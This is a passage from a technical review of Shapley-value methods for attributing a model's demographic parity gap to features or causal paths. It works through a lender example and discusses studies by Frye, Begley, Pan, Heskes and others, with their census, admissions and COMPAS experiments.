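p(0) × E[f(X) | A = 0] / p(0) − p(1) × E[f(X) | A = 1] / p(1).

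The group shares cancel, leaving E[f(X) | A = 0] − E[f(X) | A = 1]. When no features are known, every person's prediction becomes the overall average, E[f(X)]. This average is added for group 0 and subtracted for group 1, so the result is E[f(X)] − E[f(X)] = 0. The credits therefore add up to the demographic parity gap with its sign reversed. For the lender's first model, with average predictions of 0.38 and 0.62 and two groups of equal size, the sum is ½ × 2 × 0.38 − ½ × 2 × 0.62 = −0.24.

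Begley and colleagues also divide the model's accuracy among its features, using the probability that the model gives to each person's true outcome. An analyst can then compare what a feature adds to accuracy with what it adds to the gap. Begley and colleagues made this comparison for a small neural network, trained on the Adult census data, that uses twelve features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the sensitive attribute.

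Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and accounted for a major part of the gap. Dropping it would have been an easy decision if it had added little accuracy. Instead, someone has to judge whether marital status is a legitimate basis for the prediction, and the two credits show only how much it contributes to accuracy and to the gap. Its role in these data is also unsettled. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used five allocation rules, including the Shapley value, to divide a gap in yes-or-no decisions on the same census data. Under most of the rules, marital status counted against men, while age and weekly working hours counted against women.

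Begley and colleagues then trained a correction to shrink the gap and added it to the original network. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's credit in the corrected model is the sum of its credits in the original network and the correction. In the corrected model, marital status and several other features still pushed the sexes' predictions apart, but sex and relationship status offset this almost exactly. The model had therefore reached near-equal averages partly by using sex. Someone who objects to any use of sex in such decisions would want to know that, and could not learn it from the size of the gap alone.

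Begley and colleagues use the marginal value function but do not defend it as the better choice. They say in a footnote that a conditional version would be "more natural", and that they chose the marginal one for clarity because it is more common. Two of them, Frye and Feige, also co-wrote *Asymmetric Shapley values*. The credits would add up to the same gap with either value function, so this result favours neither.

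### Is correlation a fact about the model?

The main objection to independent values is that they ignore correlated features and upstream causes. When the lender's model reads only savings, the job gets no credit, although the groups differ in savings only because they differ in jobs. A reader of the credits would learn which input to look at, but not how the difference came about.

Defenders of independent values can reply that the link between jobs and savings is a fact about the applicants, not the model. It would be the same if the lender used another model or none at all, and an analyst can measure it separately. Combining this link with the model's use of each feature in one number makes that number harder to interpret. For example, a reader who sees a small conditional credit for the job cannot tell whether the model uses the job a little or not at all.

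This reply is convincing when the question is about a particular model, but sometimes the model is only a way to study something else. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal credit. A biologist would prefer the conditional ranking here, since it matters little which of several similar genes the Lasso kept. However, marginal credits did better with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. So if correlated features should share credit, one option is to choose a model that spreads its weights across them.

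Credit scoring raises questions about both the population and the lender's decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers how much each fact about an applicant changes the log-odds of the outcome in the population. The paper proves that conditional Shapley values of a model give the same answer if the model's probabilities are correct for the population and the unknown features are averaged over using probabilities, before the conversion to log-odds. Marginal values generally give a different answer. But to explain why a lender turned someone down, the paper replaces the unknown features with those of an applicant who passes, because that question is about the lender's decision.

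### When the auditor cannot run the model

Independent values also require someone to run the model on altered inputs, which an outside auditor may not be able to do. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, illustrate the problem with a university that has two course scores for each applicant. The scores are always identical, and each is the sum of two independent coin flips, one for the applicant's group and one for ability:

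X₁ = X₂ = Z + U.

The university bases admission on the first score and ignores the second.

Dutta and colleagues measure the disparity as the information, in bits, that the decision score carries about the group. Half of the time the decision score is 0 or 2, which identifies the group, and half of the time it is 1, which gives no information about it, so the disparity is ½ bit. Their interventional measure, which alters the inputs and reruns the model, assigns ½ bit to the first score and 0 to the second. Their distributional measure, which uses only the records, assigns ¼ bit to each. Shapley values divide the gap in average decision scores, which is 1, in the same proportions. Independent values assign 1 to the first score and 0 to the second, while conditional values with equal weights assign ½ to each.

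The interventional answer correctly describes how the university makes its decisions. It could still mislead an admissions committee into dropping the first score and retraining on the second, which would leave the disparity unchanged. Similarly, when Begley and colleagues retrained their census model not to use sex, credit shifted to marital status and relationship status.

An auditor who has only the applicants' scores and the university's decisions cannot tell whether the university used the first score, the second or the average of the two, because the records would be identical in each case. The records therefore cannot support an answer of ½ and 0. Dutta and colleagues call the ¼ that each score receives a "potential" contribution, because the auditor cannot check whether changing that score would change the disparity. The distributional measure also works when people make the final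 decision and consider things that are not in the records. The potential contributions may then add up to less than the total disparity, and the shortfall is the part that the recorded features cannot account for.

An analysis of records alone can also miss discrimination that access to the model would expose. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, a university admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other. Half of each group gets in, so the total disparity is zero, and the distributional measure assigns zero to both the group and the score. The interventional measure assigns ½ bit to the group and −½ bit to the score, which shows that the university uses group membership and that the score masks the effect.

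Independent Shapley values would miss the discrimination in this case even with full access to the model. The group and the score get equal credit for each applicant, +¼ each for an admission and −¼ each for a rejection. Both outcomes are equally common in the two groups, so each feature's share of the gap is zero. The model would also pass the equal-treatment test of Mougan and colleagues, because the credits have the same joint distribution in both groups. To find the discrimination, an auditor would have to compare applicants from different groups who have the same score.

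## The case for asymmetric values: credit the earlier causes

Independent Shapley values show which inputs a model responds to, but they treat an input that causes the others the same as one that results from them. In the lender's original example, they give savings 0.08 of the 0.24 gap. Asymmetric values with a distal ordering give that 0.08 to the job instead. The argument for asymmetric values is that people who want to know where a gap comes from often already know something about the causes, and the explanation should use that knowledge.

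### Why equal credit can hide a cause

Frye and colleagues target the symmetry axiom. With the conditional value function, this axiom applies only to features that carry identical information about the prediction. Apart from features that carry no information, these are usually features that determine each other.

Suppose every applicant with a permanent job has savings and nobody else does. The lender's model then gives 0.9 to people who have both and 0.1 to people who have neither, so the gap is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. Symmetry requires the job and savings to get 0.16 each. The credits would be the same if savings led to jobs, so an analyst who knows the causal direction cannot use that knowledge. A distal ordering gives 0.32 to the job and 0 to savings. Frye and colleagues also like this result because it is sparser, crediting one fundamental feature and none of its duplicates.

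A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where Frye and colleagues' paper appeared, found this argument "a bit circular". The argument explains why symmetry is inconvenient for someone who wants causes to get more credit, but not why everyone should want that. It also covers only exact duplicates, while changing the ordering moves credit between features that are merely correlated. In the original example, a quarter of the people with permanent jobs have no savings, yet the distal ordering still attributes none of the gap to savings.

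Another reviewer asked what happens if the model has not learned the causal relationship and uses both features equally. The lender's model does this, since its two coefficients are the same, so credits of 0.24 and 0 would be wrong as a description of the model itself. They make sense only as a description of how a difference between the groups reaches the prediction, which depends on the causal graph as well as the model.

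### What remains without symmetry

The other three axioms hold for any weights on the orderings that add up to 1. Efficiency holds because each feature's contribution starts from the value where the previous one stopped, so the contributions along any ordering add up to the same total. Taking a weighted average over the orderings keeps that total. Nullity holds because a feature that never changes v contributes nothing in any ordering, and linearity holds because every contribution is a difference between two values of v.

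Game theorists studied such rules, under the names quasivalues and random-order values, long before anyone applied them to machine learning. *Value theory without symmetry* (2000) describes a version in which players arrive at random times between 0 and 1, and each receives their expected contribution to the group already there. The result is the ordinary Shapley value if all the arrival times have the same distribution, but it can differ if some players tend to arrive earlier than others.

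The drawback of giving up symmetry is that Shapley's other three axioms allow a whole family of rules, whereas all four together allow only one. If w is the weight on the ordering that puts the job first, the job's share of the lender's gap is 0.12 + 0.12w, which can be anything from 0.12 to 0.24. The axioms don't determine w, so the analyst has to choose it based on the causal graph and the question they want to answer.

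Once the analyst has chosen an ordering, the credits have an exact meaning. Let Δ(S) be the gap that would remain if everyone received the average prediction for people who share their values on the features in S:

Δ(S) = E[v(S) | A = 1] − E[v(S) | A = 0].

A feature's share of the gap is the change in Δ when the feature enters. If the lender gave everyone with a permanent job the average score for such people, 0.8, and everyone else 0.2, the gap would be 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24. The job therefore gets 0.24 when it enters first. Scores based on savings alone would produce a gap of 0.12, so savings get 0.12 in the proximate ordering.

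Frye and colleagues tested the same interpretation on model accuracy, using one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps each. Time gives the causal order, so the causal graph isn't in dispute. They trained a neural network to detect seizures, then trained separate networks that received only the first steps of each recording. The running total of the asymmetric credits closely matched the accuracy of these restricted networks. The asymmetric credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while independent Shapley values were spread over the whole recording.

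The match supports reading an early feature's credit as what it can predict by itself, and a later feature's credit as what it adds to the earlier ones. But it doesn't make the first 25 steps special, since each recording starts at an arbitrary moment. A reviewer reasonably asked why shifting credit to the beginning gives a better explanation.

The ordering also works differently when the features are effects of the outcome. Suppose a disease causes inflammation, which causes fever, and a model predicts the disease from these two symptoms. Inflammation enters first, and fever adds nothing if it depends only on inflammation. In a chain that runs towards the outcome, such as job → savings → repayment, the job enters first and keeps the credit for what it contributes through savings. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises asymmetric values as inconsistent because an intermediate variable affects a feature's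 credit differently depending on whether the chain runs towards the outcome or away from it.

### The census experiment

Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts whether someone in the Adult census data has a high income. The network was 84.7% accurate on the test data, compared with about 76% for always choosing the more common answer. They computed independent values, conditional values with equal weights, and asymmetric values that placed four features, including sex, before all the others. Sex had a small independent value but the largest asymmetric one. When sex enters early, it gets credit for what it reveals about later features, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife.

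These values divide the model's accuracy, not the demographic parity gap. For each person, Frye and colleagues explain the probability that the model gives to the true outcome, then average the credits over everyone. The averaged credits add up to the average probability given to the true outcome, minus what that average would be if each person received the prediction for someone chosen at random. The 84.7% accuracy is a different measure, the share of people for whom the model gives the true outcome the higher probability.

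Suppose the lender's original model gives the correct probability of repayment for every applicant. The average probability of the true outcome is 0.50 if the lender knows nothing about the applicants and 0.74 if it knows their jobs and savings, an improvement of 0.24. If the lender knows only their group, the average is 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.529. By entering first, the group would get 0.029 of the improvement, or 12%, but it would get all of the demographic parity gap, which also happens to be 0.24.

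The census result therefore shows that sex carries a lot of information about income in these data. It gives no estimate of how much of the gap between men and women comes from education, occupation or marital status.

### When the sensitive attribute comes first

As the lender's example showed, A takes the whole gap when it enters first. The other features' credits must then add up to zero, but in fact each one is zero. To see why, let feature i enter after a set S that contains A. Its average contribution in group a is

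E[ E[f(X) | X_S, X_i] − E[f(X) | X_S] | A = a ].

By the law of iterated expectations, the size-weighted average of the subgroup averages equals the average of the whole group. Because S contains A, every subgroup lies within one group. Both terms therefore average to E[f(X) | A = a], and their difference is zero.

The proof works for any order after A, but it requires the conditional value function.

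The answer is correct, since the gap is by definition a difference between the groups, but an auditor knew that before running the analysis. Weighting all orderings equally only reduces the problem. Without A, conditional Shapley values give the job 0.18 and savings 0.06. If A is included, it comes first in a third of the orderings and gets the whole gap each time. Averaged over all six orderings, A gets 0.10, the job 0.10 and savings 0.04. The job's share has almost halved, although the model and the applicants are the same.

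### A test for unresolved discrimination

Frye and colleagues propose a fairness test based on placing A later. In their example, men and women apply to different departments of a college, some more competitive than others. If department choice is a legitimate reason for different admission rates, it is a resolving variable. Any influence of gender that does not pass through a resolving variable is unresolved discrimination.

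The test gives equal weight to every ordering in which the resolving variables enter before the sensitive attribute, and zero weight to the rest. The sensitive attribute then gets credit only for what it adds once the resolving variables are known.

If the job is the resolving variable in the lender example, three orderings remain: job, group, savings; job, savings, group; and savings, job, group. In the first, learning the group does not change any applicant's expected score, because savings depend only on the job. In the other two, the job and savings determine the score before the group is added. The group variable A therefore receives zero for every applicant, and the test detects no unresolved discrimination.

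| Orderings allowed | Group (A) | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group first | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Job before group | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Savings before group | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Savings, then group, then job | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

Frye and colleagues tried the test on two sets of simulated college applications. Each records gender, department, test score and whether the applicant got in. In the "fair" set, admission depends only on the department and the score. The college admits 62% of men and 38% of women because women apply more often to the competitive department. In the "unfair" set, unrecorded referrals also help applicants, and men receive them more often. The college then admits 64% of men and 36% of women, so the admission rates alone barely distinguish the two cases.

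They trained a small neural network on each set and required department to enter before gender. Gender's credit vanished in the fair set and was clearly above zero in the unfair one. As in the census experiment, the credits divide the model's accuracy.

The equations printed in the paper do not match its description. In the fair set, the probability of admission is

sigmoid(score + 2 × department − 1),

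where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Department is 1 for 80% of women and 20% of men, and the paper calls department 1 the more competitive one. But a value of 1 raises the probability of admission, from about 30% to 70% on average. The printed equation therefore admits 62% of women and 38% of men. Swapping the departments restores the published figures. In the unfair set, the printed equations admit about 55% of women and 45% of men, and the same swap gives 66% of men and 34% of women, close to the published 64% and 36%. The error looks like a misprint, and it does not affect the logic of the test, because referrals favour men within each department either way.

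#### What a zero or non-zero result means

The simulation does not show that the test needs asymmetric values. In the fair set, a model that had learned the true probabilities would ignore gender once it had the department and the score, so gender's independent value would also be zero. In the unfair set, the model would use gender as a stand-in for referrals, so gender's independent value would not be zero. Frye and colleagues say that symmetric values cannot judge the fairness of either process because both networks respond to all three features, but a well-trained network would respond only slightly to gender in the fair set. One reviewer asked how existing methods performed on this task.

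The asymmetric test has a clearer advantage when the model does not use the sensitive attribute A. Suppose the lender can justify differences that come from savings, but not those that come from jobs. Independent values give A zero because the model does not use it. Asymmetric values give A 0.12 if it enters right after savings, which correctly shows that savings do not account for the whole gap.

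A's credit depends on the exact weighting of the orderings. The rule in the paper requires only that savings come before A, so the job may also come before A. It does in two of the three allowed orderings, where A has nothing left to add, and A's average credit falls to 0.04. A proxy that nobody has accepted as legitimate can thus receive most of the credit that would otherwise indicate discrimination. This problem does not arise in the simulated colleges because test scores there do not differ between men and women.

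Even 0.12 understates the unresolved part. The model's direct use of the job contributes 0.16 to the gap, but savings get some of the credit because they carry information about jobs. The same thing would happen in the unfair college. With the departments swapped, referrals make men's admission rate about 11 percentage points higher than women's within each department. But because department partly predicts gender, and hence referrals, crediting department first would give it 25 points of the 32-point gap and gender only 7.

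Dividing the gap can also hide discrimination that dividing accuracy would reveal. If one department favoured men and another favoured women, gender's contributions to the gap could cancel, even though gender would still help to predict who gets in. It is therefore safer to divide accuracy when testing whether there is any discrimination.

A credit above zero does not prove discrimination either. Suppose research experience is missing from the data but influences both which department people choose and whether they get in. Gender and experience both affect department, so comparing men and women in the same department can create an association between gender and experience. Gender would then help predict admission even if the college treated equally experienced men and women the same.

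A zero, however, is reassuring only if the resolving variables were well chosen. If the college steered women towards the competitive department, the result would still be zero. One reviewer objected that the method contains a "hidden" definition of fairness, in which a group difference is acceptable if other recorded variables account for it.

Reviewers also noticed that the two experiments use opposite orders. The census experiment puts sex before the other features, while the admissions experiment puts gender after department. Each order suits its experiment's question, which is how much sex predicts in total for the census data and what gender adds once department is known for the admissions data. But the analyst has to choose the question before the causal graph is useful. The area chair, who leaned towards accepting the paper, wrote that Frye and colleagues had not addressed when to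 use the causal order and when to reverse it.

### Computing the values

A causal order reduces the number of calculations. The conditional value of a set of features does not depend on the order in which they entered, so software can evaluate each permitted set once and count how many orderings pass through it. Van de Wiel and colleagues turn this into a formula. The weight on a set S, for feature i, is

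N(S) × N(features after i) / N(all features),

where N is the number of permitted ways to order a set. If genes must come before disease state and age can go anywhere, disease state enters after genes alone in one of the three permitted orderings and after genes and age in two, so its weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The saving grows quickly. With nine features, three of which have a fixed order, there are 60,480 permitted orderings but only 256 permitted sets.

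The *shapr* package computes asymmetric values from a list of features arranged in tiers. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* (Olsen) demonstrates it on the bike-rental data, with seven features in three tiers: the date, two measures of season and four of weather. Ordinary Shapley values use all 2⁷ = 128 sets of features, while asymmetric values use only the 20 consistent with the causal order. The time to explain 144 predictions fell from 34 seconds to 9 with one estimation method and from 7 seconds to 2 with another. The package samples the sets in stages and can stop early, so the time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of sets.

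The harder task is to estimate the average prediction for people who share a given set of values. *shapr* offers several methods, which can give different results. In Olsen's example, the method that assumes normally distributed features gave the date noticeably smaller credits than the other two. With hundreds of features, a direct estimate is impractical. Van de Wiel and colleagues summarised the activity of 500 genes in ten components before estimating how that activity related to the patients' other features.

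Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that a causal order can make an intractable problem tractable. They consider Naive Bayes data, in which one feature causes all the others, and the others are independent once that feature is known. Computing ordinary conditional Shapley values for such data is #P-hard, even for a model that uses a single feature, so no efficient algorithm exists under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. In the asymmetric version, the common cause always enters first. The remaining features are then independent, and efficient algorithms for independent features already exist for some models, including decision trees.

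For causal graphs shaped like a tree, with one root and at most one direct cause per feature, Companeetz and colleagues group the orderings that place the same features before the feature of interest. They tested this on *Child*, a standard medical network that they simplified by removing some arrows. The simplified network has 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orderings but an average of only about 2,003 groups per feature, and their program found all the groups in less than a second.

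They also prove that a tree of depth h with l end points has at most hˡ + 1 groups per feature. Because l is the exponent, a wide tree can require a lot of computation even if it is shallow. For example, if one cause has 20 direct effects, each effect has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 groups. For such a graph, the Naive Bayes result provides a faster method if the model is simple enough.

For more complicated graphs, Companeetz and colleagues sample the permitted orderings at random. With 1,000 samples on *Child*, the average error was about 8% of the true value, and the largest relative errors occurred for features with very little credit. This weakens the discrimination test, which depends on distinguishing a small credit from zero. The exact results also take the network's probabilities as given and treat its arrows as causal, which Companeetz and colleagues acknowledge is not always justified. An auditor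 working from real records would have to estimate the probabilities and justify treating the arrows as causal.

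## The case for crediting causal paths instead of features

Independent and distal asymmetric values credit different features for 0.08 of the lender's gap, the part that runs from jobs through savings to the prediction. Pan and colleagues' method, FACTS (Fairness-Aware Causal paTh decompoSition), credits paths instead of features, dividing the gap among the active paths between the sensitive attribute and the prediction. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also describe an unrelated method called FACTS, which looks for changes that would turn rejections into approvals.

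The argument for crediting paths is that one number per feature cannot show how a group difference reaches the prediction, and different paths call for different remedies. In the COVID-19 example, unequal access to care is a main source of the difference between racial groups, but access depends on both economic status and food insecurity. A method that credits features would give a single number for access to care, but health officials need one for each cause because the two causes call for different policies.

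The job's distal credit of 0.24 has the same problem. If people without permanent jobs saved as much as people with them, 0.08 of the lender's gap would disappear and 0.16 would remain, but the lender can't work that out from the 0.24 alone.

### How FACTS works

FACTS starts by listing the active paths. The search begins at the sensitive attribute A and extends each path by one feature at a time until it reaches the prediction. Every part of an active path is itself active, so the search can drop a path as soon as it stops being active. The lender's original graph has two:

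- the job path, A → X₁ → prediction
- the job–savings path, A → X₁ → X₂ → prediction.

Next, the analyst fits each feature from the features just before it on the paths:

X₁ = g₁(A, E₁) and X₂ = g₂(X₁, E₂).

The error terms E₁ and E₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's job and savings. FACTS assumes these terms are independent of each other and of the features that come before. Features that are not on any active path keep their actual values throughout.

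The third step treats each path as a switch. A path that is on carries the person's true group, a. A path that is off carries a group a′ drawn at random from the population. If only the job path is on, the value is

v(job path) = E[ f(x₁, g₂(g₁(a′, e₁), e₂)) ],

averaged over a′. The model reads the person's real job status, together with the savings they would have had with the job status that goes with the random group.

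Finally, FACTS switches the paths on one at a time, records how much each one changes the value, and averages over all orderings of the paths. It averages each path's contribution within each group and takes the difference between the groups, as for features. With every path on, the value is the person's actual prediction. With every path off, it depends only on the error terms and the random draw, which have the same distribution in both groups. The differences therefore add up to the gap.

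For the lender, suppose that 30% of people would have a permanent job in either group, 40% would have one only in group 1, and 30% would have one in neither. This reproduces the job rates of 70% and 30%. The job path matters only for the 40% whose job depends on their group. With the path off, they have a job with probability 0.5. Switching it on raises that probability to 1 in group 1 and lowers it to 0 in group 0. Since a job adds 0.4 to the prediction, their prediction rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in group 1 and falls by the same amount in group 0. Averaged over everyone in each group, the contribution is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in group 1 and −0.08 in group 0, so the job path accounts for 0.16 of the gap.

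Savings depend on the job for half of all people, while a quarter would save anyway and a quarter never would. The job–savings path therefore affects half as many people, 20%, by the same 0.2. It accounts for 0.04 − (−0.04) = 0.08 of the gap.

We cannot confirm the 30/40/30 split from the data, because nobody belongs to both groups. Some people might have a job only if they were in group 0. The exact split does not matter in an additive model, since any split with job rates of 70% and 30% gives the same 0.16 and 0.08.

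Unlike many earlier path methods, FACTS includes active paths that are not causal, such as a path from religion back to birthplace and on to the prediction. For this path, FACTS fits a model that predicts birthplace from religion, even though changing someone's religion would not change where they were born, so the contribution of such a path measures an association rather than the effect of an intervention.

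### When the direction of an arrow is unknown

An analyst may know that one of two features influences the other without knowing which. Suppose the group (A) directly affects both job and savings, and the arrow between job and savings could point either way. The paths A → job → savings → prediction and A → savings → job → prediction cannot both be active, so FACTS cannot use both.

Running the analysis for every possible set of directions could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs with ten undecided arrows. Pan and colleagues instead merge the features in question into a group and treat it as a single variable. They keep merging until the order of all neighbouring groups along the paths is clear. The lender would then have one path, from A through jobs and savings together, which would receive the whole gap. This avoids assuming a direction the lender doesn't know, but it no longer shows how much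 of the gap passes through jobs and how much through savings.

An arrow of unknown direction does not always require a merger. If A's only neighbour is the job, every path from A reaches the job first, whichever way the arrow between them points.

### How path contributions relate to feature credits

For an additive model, the contributions of all paths that end in the same feature add up to that feature's independent Shapley value. A path ending in feature j can change only one term of the model, gⱼ(xⱼ), and turning on all such paths moves that term from its average under a random group to its actual value. That average is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. This leaves the difference between the groups' averages of gⱼ(Xⱼ), which is the feature's independent share of the gap. In the lender's case, the job path ends in the job and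 the job–savings path ends in savings, so the job's share is 0.16 and savings' share is 0.08.

Grouping the paths by their first feature instead gives the distal asymmetric values. Both of the lender's paths start with the job, so the job gets 0.24 and savings get nothing. The two methods therefore group the same path contributions differently.

The second match no longer holds if A also affects a later feature directly. Suppose people in group 1 inherit more, so that the probability of having savings is 0.15 + 0.5·X₁ + 0.2·A. Now 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have savings, and the gap rises to 0.32. A third path, A → X₂ → prediction, contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

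| Path | Contribution | First feature | Last feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → job → prediction | 0.16 | Job | Job |
| A → job → savings → prediction | 0.08 | Job | Savings |
| A → savings → prediction | 0.08 | Savings | Savings |

Grouping the paths by their last feature gives each feature 0.16, which still equals the independent values. Grouping them by their first feature gives the job 0.24 and savings 0.08, but the distal values are about 0.253 and 0.067. Conditioning on a permanent job makes savings more likely both because the job helps the person save and because the person is more likely to belong to group 1, whose members inherit more. The job's distal credit therefore includes some of the inheritance effect. The distal values match the first-feature grouping exactly if all of A's influence starts with a single feature, as in the original example.

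Interactions can break both matches. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a permanent job and nobody in group 0 does. A savings plan accepts only group 1 members with jobs, and the lender approves only people who have both a job and savings. The gap in approval rates is 1. All three paths must be on before anyone in group 1 can be sure of approval, so FACTS gives each path a third of the gap.

When paths are grouped by their last feature, the job gets 1/3 and savings 2/3, while the independent values are 1/2 each. When paths are grouped by their first feature, the job gets 2/3 and savings 1/3, while the distal values are 1 and 0. An interaction does not always cause these differences. For the lender's earlier model f = 0.1 + 0.8·X₁·X₂, with the original applicants, FACTS gives 0.16 and 0.08, the same as the independent values.

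### Tests of FACTS

Pan and colleagues compare FACTS with path-specific effects, an older way to measure what each path contributes. The older method changes A along one path at a time and leaves the other paths as they were. These effects need not add up to the gap. In the savings-plan example, sending the value for group 1 along just one path never gets anyone in group 0 approved, so all three effects are zero although the gap is 1.

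The tests used simulated data with ten features, the Adult census data, and COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending within two years. On each dataset, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network and an XGBoost model on five random splits. The table lists the neural network's figure first. Lower figures are better, and an error of 0.10 in the total means that the contributions added up to 10% more or less than the gap.

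| Test | FACTS | Path-specific effects |
|---|---|---|
| Error against known contributions, linear simulation | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Error against known contributions, non-linear simulation | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.14, 0.20 |
| Error in the total, both simulations | 0.01 throughout | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Error in the total, Adult | 0.07, 0.10 | 0.23, 0.29 |
| Error in the total, COMPAS | 0.06, 0.15 | 0.59, 0.66 |

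FACTS does clearly better on the totals for real data. Its advantage on the known contributions is smaller, and it disappears for the linear simulation with XGBoost. Those contributions were known only because Pan and colleagues gave the simulated data a symmetric structure, so the test provides little evidence about graphs whose paths differ in length and strength.

In theory, FACTS should have no error in the total. An error can arise if the fitted functions leave some of the group difference in the error terms, which the method assumes are unrelated to the group. An error of up to 15% can exceed the contribution of many individual paths. Even a correct total would not prove that the division is right, because independent and asymmetric values both always add up to the gap but divide it differently.

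### Splitting direct from indirect effects

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which are based on interventions and give the job 0.20 of the lender's gap and savings 0.04, keep one number per feature but split it into two parts. When the job enters first, its contribution consists of

- a direct effect, E[f(x₁, X₂)] − E[f(X₁, X₂)], from changing the job while savings keep their usual distribution
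- an indirect effect, E[f(x₁, X₂) | do(X₁ = x₁)] − E[f(x₁, X₂)], from the change in savings that the job causes.

The direct path contributes 0.16 and the indirect path 0.08. When savings enter first, only the direct effect remains for the other feature, so averaging the two orderings divides the indirect 0.08 equally between the two features that produce it. Someone who sees only the resulting values, 0.20 and 0.04, could not recover the path contributions without knowing how the indirect effect was divided.

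Causal Shapley values handle hidden causes better than asymmetric Shapley values do. In the lender's model that uses only savings, the job's asymmetric value is 0.08 whether jobs and savings influence each other or a hidden factor such as family wealth causes both. Its causal value is also 0.08 if they influence each other, but it is 0 if a hidden factor causes both, because setting someone's job would then not change their savings.

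To get this benefit, the analyst needs only a partial causal order and a judgement about whether a common cause or mutual influence links the features in each tied set. This is less than FACTS requires.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on bike rentals for two days, one in October and one in December, with similar predictions and temperatures of about 13 °C. Independent values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values mostly credit the season, and causal Shapley values credit both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural. They also cite psychological theories that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events, which would favour asymmetric values. They call for studies with users.

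### Crediting the arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to every arrow in the causal graph. It compares a person with a background case, such as a typical patient. At first, every arrow passes on the background value of the feature it starts from. The algorithm then updates one arrow at a time and follows the change to the prediction before it updates another branch. Each arrow on that route gets credit for the resulting change in the prediction, and the algorithm averages this credit over the possible update orders.

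The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out of it. For the lender's gap, 0.24 flows from A to the job. Of this, 0.16 goes straight to the prediction and 0.08 reaches it through savings. Any cut that separates A from the prediction crosses arrows worth 0.24 in total. A cut next to the prediction gives the independent values, 0.16 for the job and 0.08 for savings. A cut next to A gives 0.24, the distal value of the job. Wang and colleagues use such cuts to argue that independent and asymmetric values describe the same system, but with the boundary of the "model" in different places.

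In linear models, Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error on simulated data and on a US health survey. On the survey, independent values had an average error of 0 for direct effects and 0.8 for indirect ones, and asymmetric values had errors of 1.5 and 0.6. The comparison favours Shapley Flow by design, since a method that gives each feature one number cannot match two different targets, but it does show how much a single number can leave out.

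With interactions, methods that follow paths can still assign different credit. In the savings-plan example, Shapley Flow uses only orderings that keep the two paths through the job together, either before or after the direct path through savings. FACTS also allows orderings that put the direct path between them. Shapley Flow therefore gives 1/2 to the direct path and 1/4 to each path through the job, while FACTS gives each path 1/3.

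Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also credit arrows, but then add up the credit for the arrows leaving each feature to get one number per feature. Their method, DAG-SHAP, responds to what they see as a flaw in asymmetric values, which is that a cause always has to enter before its effect and so can never get credit for what the two achieve together once the effect is in place.

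One example is a model that multiplies X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1. Both features equal 1 for the person in question, and the background value is 0. If X₁ enters first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1/2, and X₂ adds the other 1/2. Under DAG-SHAP, the arrow X₁ → X₂ must enter before X₂ → prediction, but X₁ → prediction can enter at any time. When X₁ → prediction enters last, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Averaging over the three permitted orders gives X₁ 2/3 of the credit and X₂ 1/3.

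The objection depends on the interaction, so an auditor with an additive model can ignore it. In the lender's additive model, the arrow from the job to the prediction contributes 0.16 no matter when it enters, so DAG-SHAP gives the job 0.24 and savings 0, the same as the distal values.

| Method | What it reports for the lender's gap of 0.24 |
|---|---|
| FACTS | Job path 0.16, job–savings path 0.08 |
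| Causal Shapley values | Job 0.20 (0.16 direct, 0.04 indirect), savings 0.04 |
| Shapley Flow | A → job 0.24, job → prediction 0.16, job → savings 0.08, savings → prediction 0.08 |
| DAG-SHAP | Job → prediction 0.16, job → savings 0.08, savings → prediction 0 |

Sun and colleagues also criticise Shapley Flow for assuming that only features without causes of their own can contribute anything new. This criticism seems unfair, because Wang and colleagues give each feature its own noise source so that it can contribute something new.

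DAG-SHAP came closest to the benchmark in every test, across one simulated and two real datasets with two kinds of model each. For a neural network on census data, its average error was 0.12, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values and 0.63 for asymmetric ones. However, Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting features into copies with one outgoing arrow each and then computing asymmetric causal values, so it already assumes the disputed claim that arrows are the right unit of credit.

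### What path methods cost

Independent values need no causal graph, and asymmetric values need only a partial order. FACTS requires knowing which features are connected, and Shapley Flow requires every arrow and its direction. FACTS also assumes that no hidden factor affects two features at once. If family wealth drives both jobs and savings but is missing from the lender's data, FACTS could still attribute 0.08 of the gap to the job–savings path, even though a programme that gave people permanent jobs would not remove that part of the gap.

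A good fit does not show that the graph is right. Pan and colleagues rely on a proof that suitable functions with independent error terms always exist, so an analyst could also find them for a graph with the wrong arrows.

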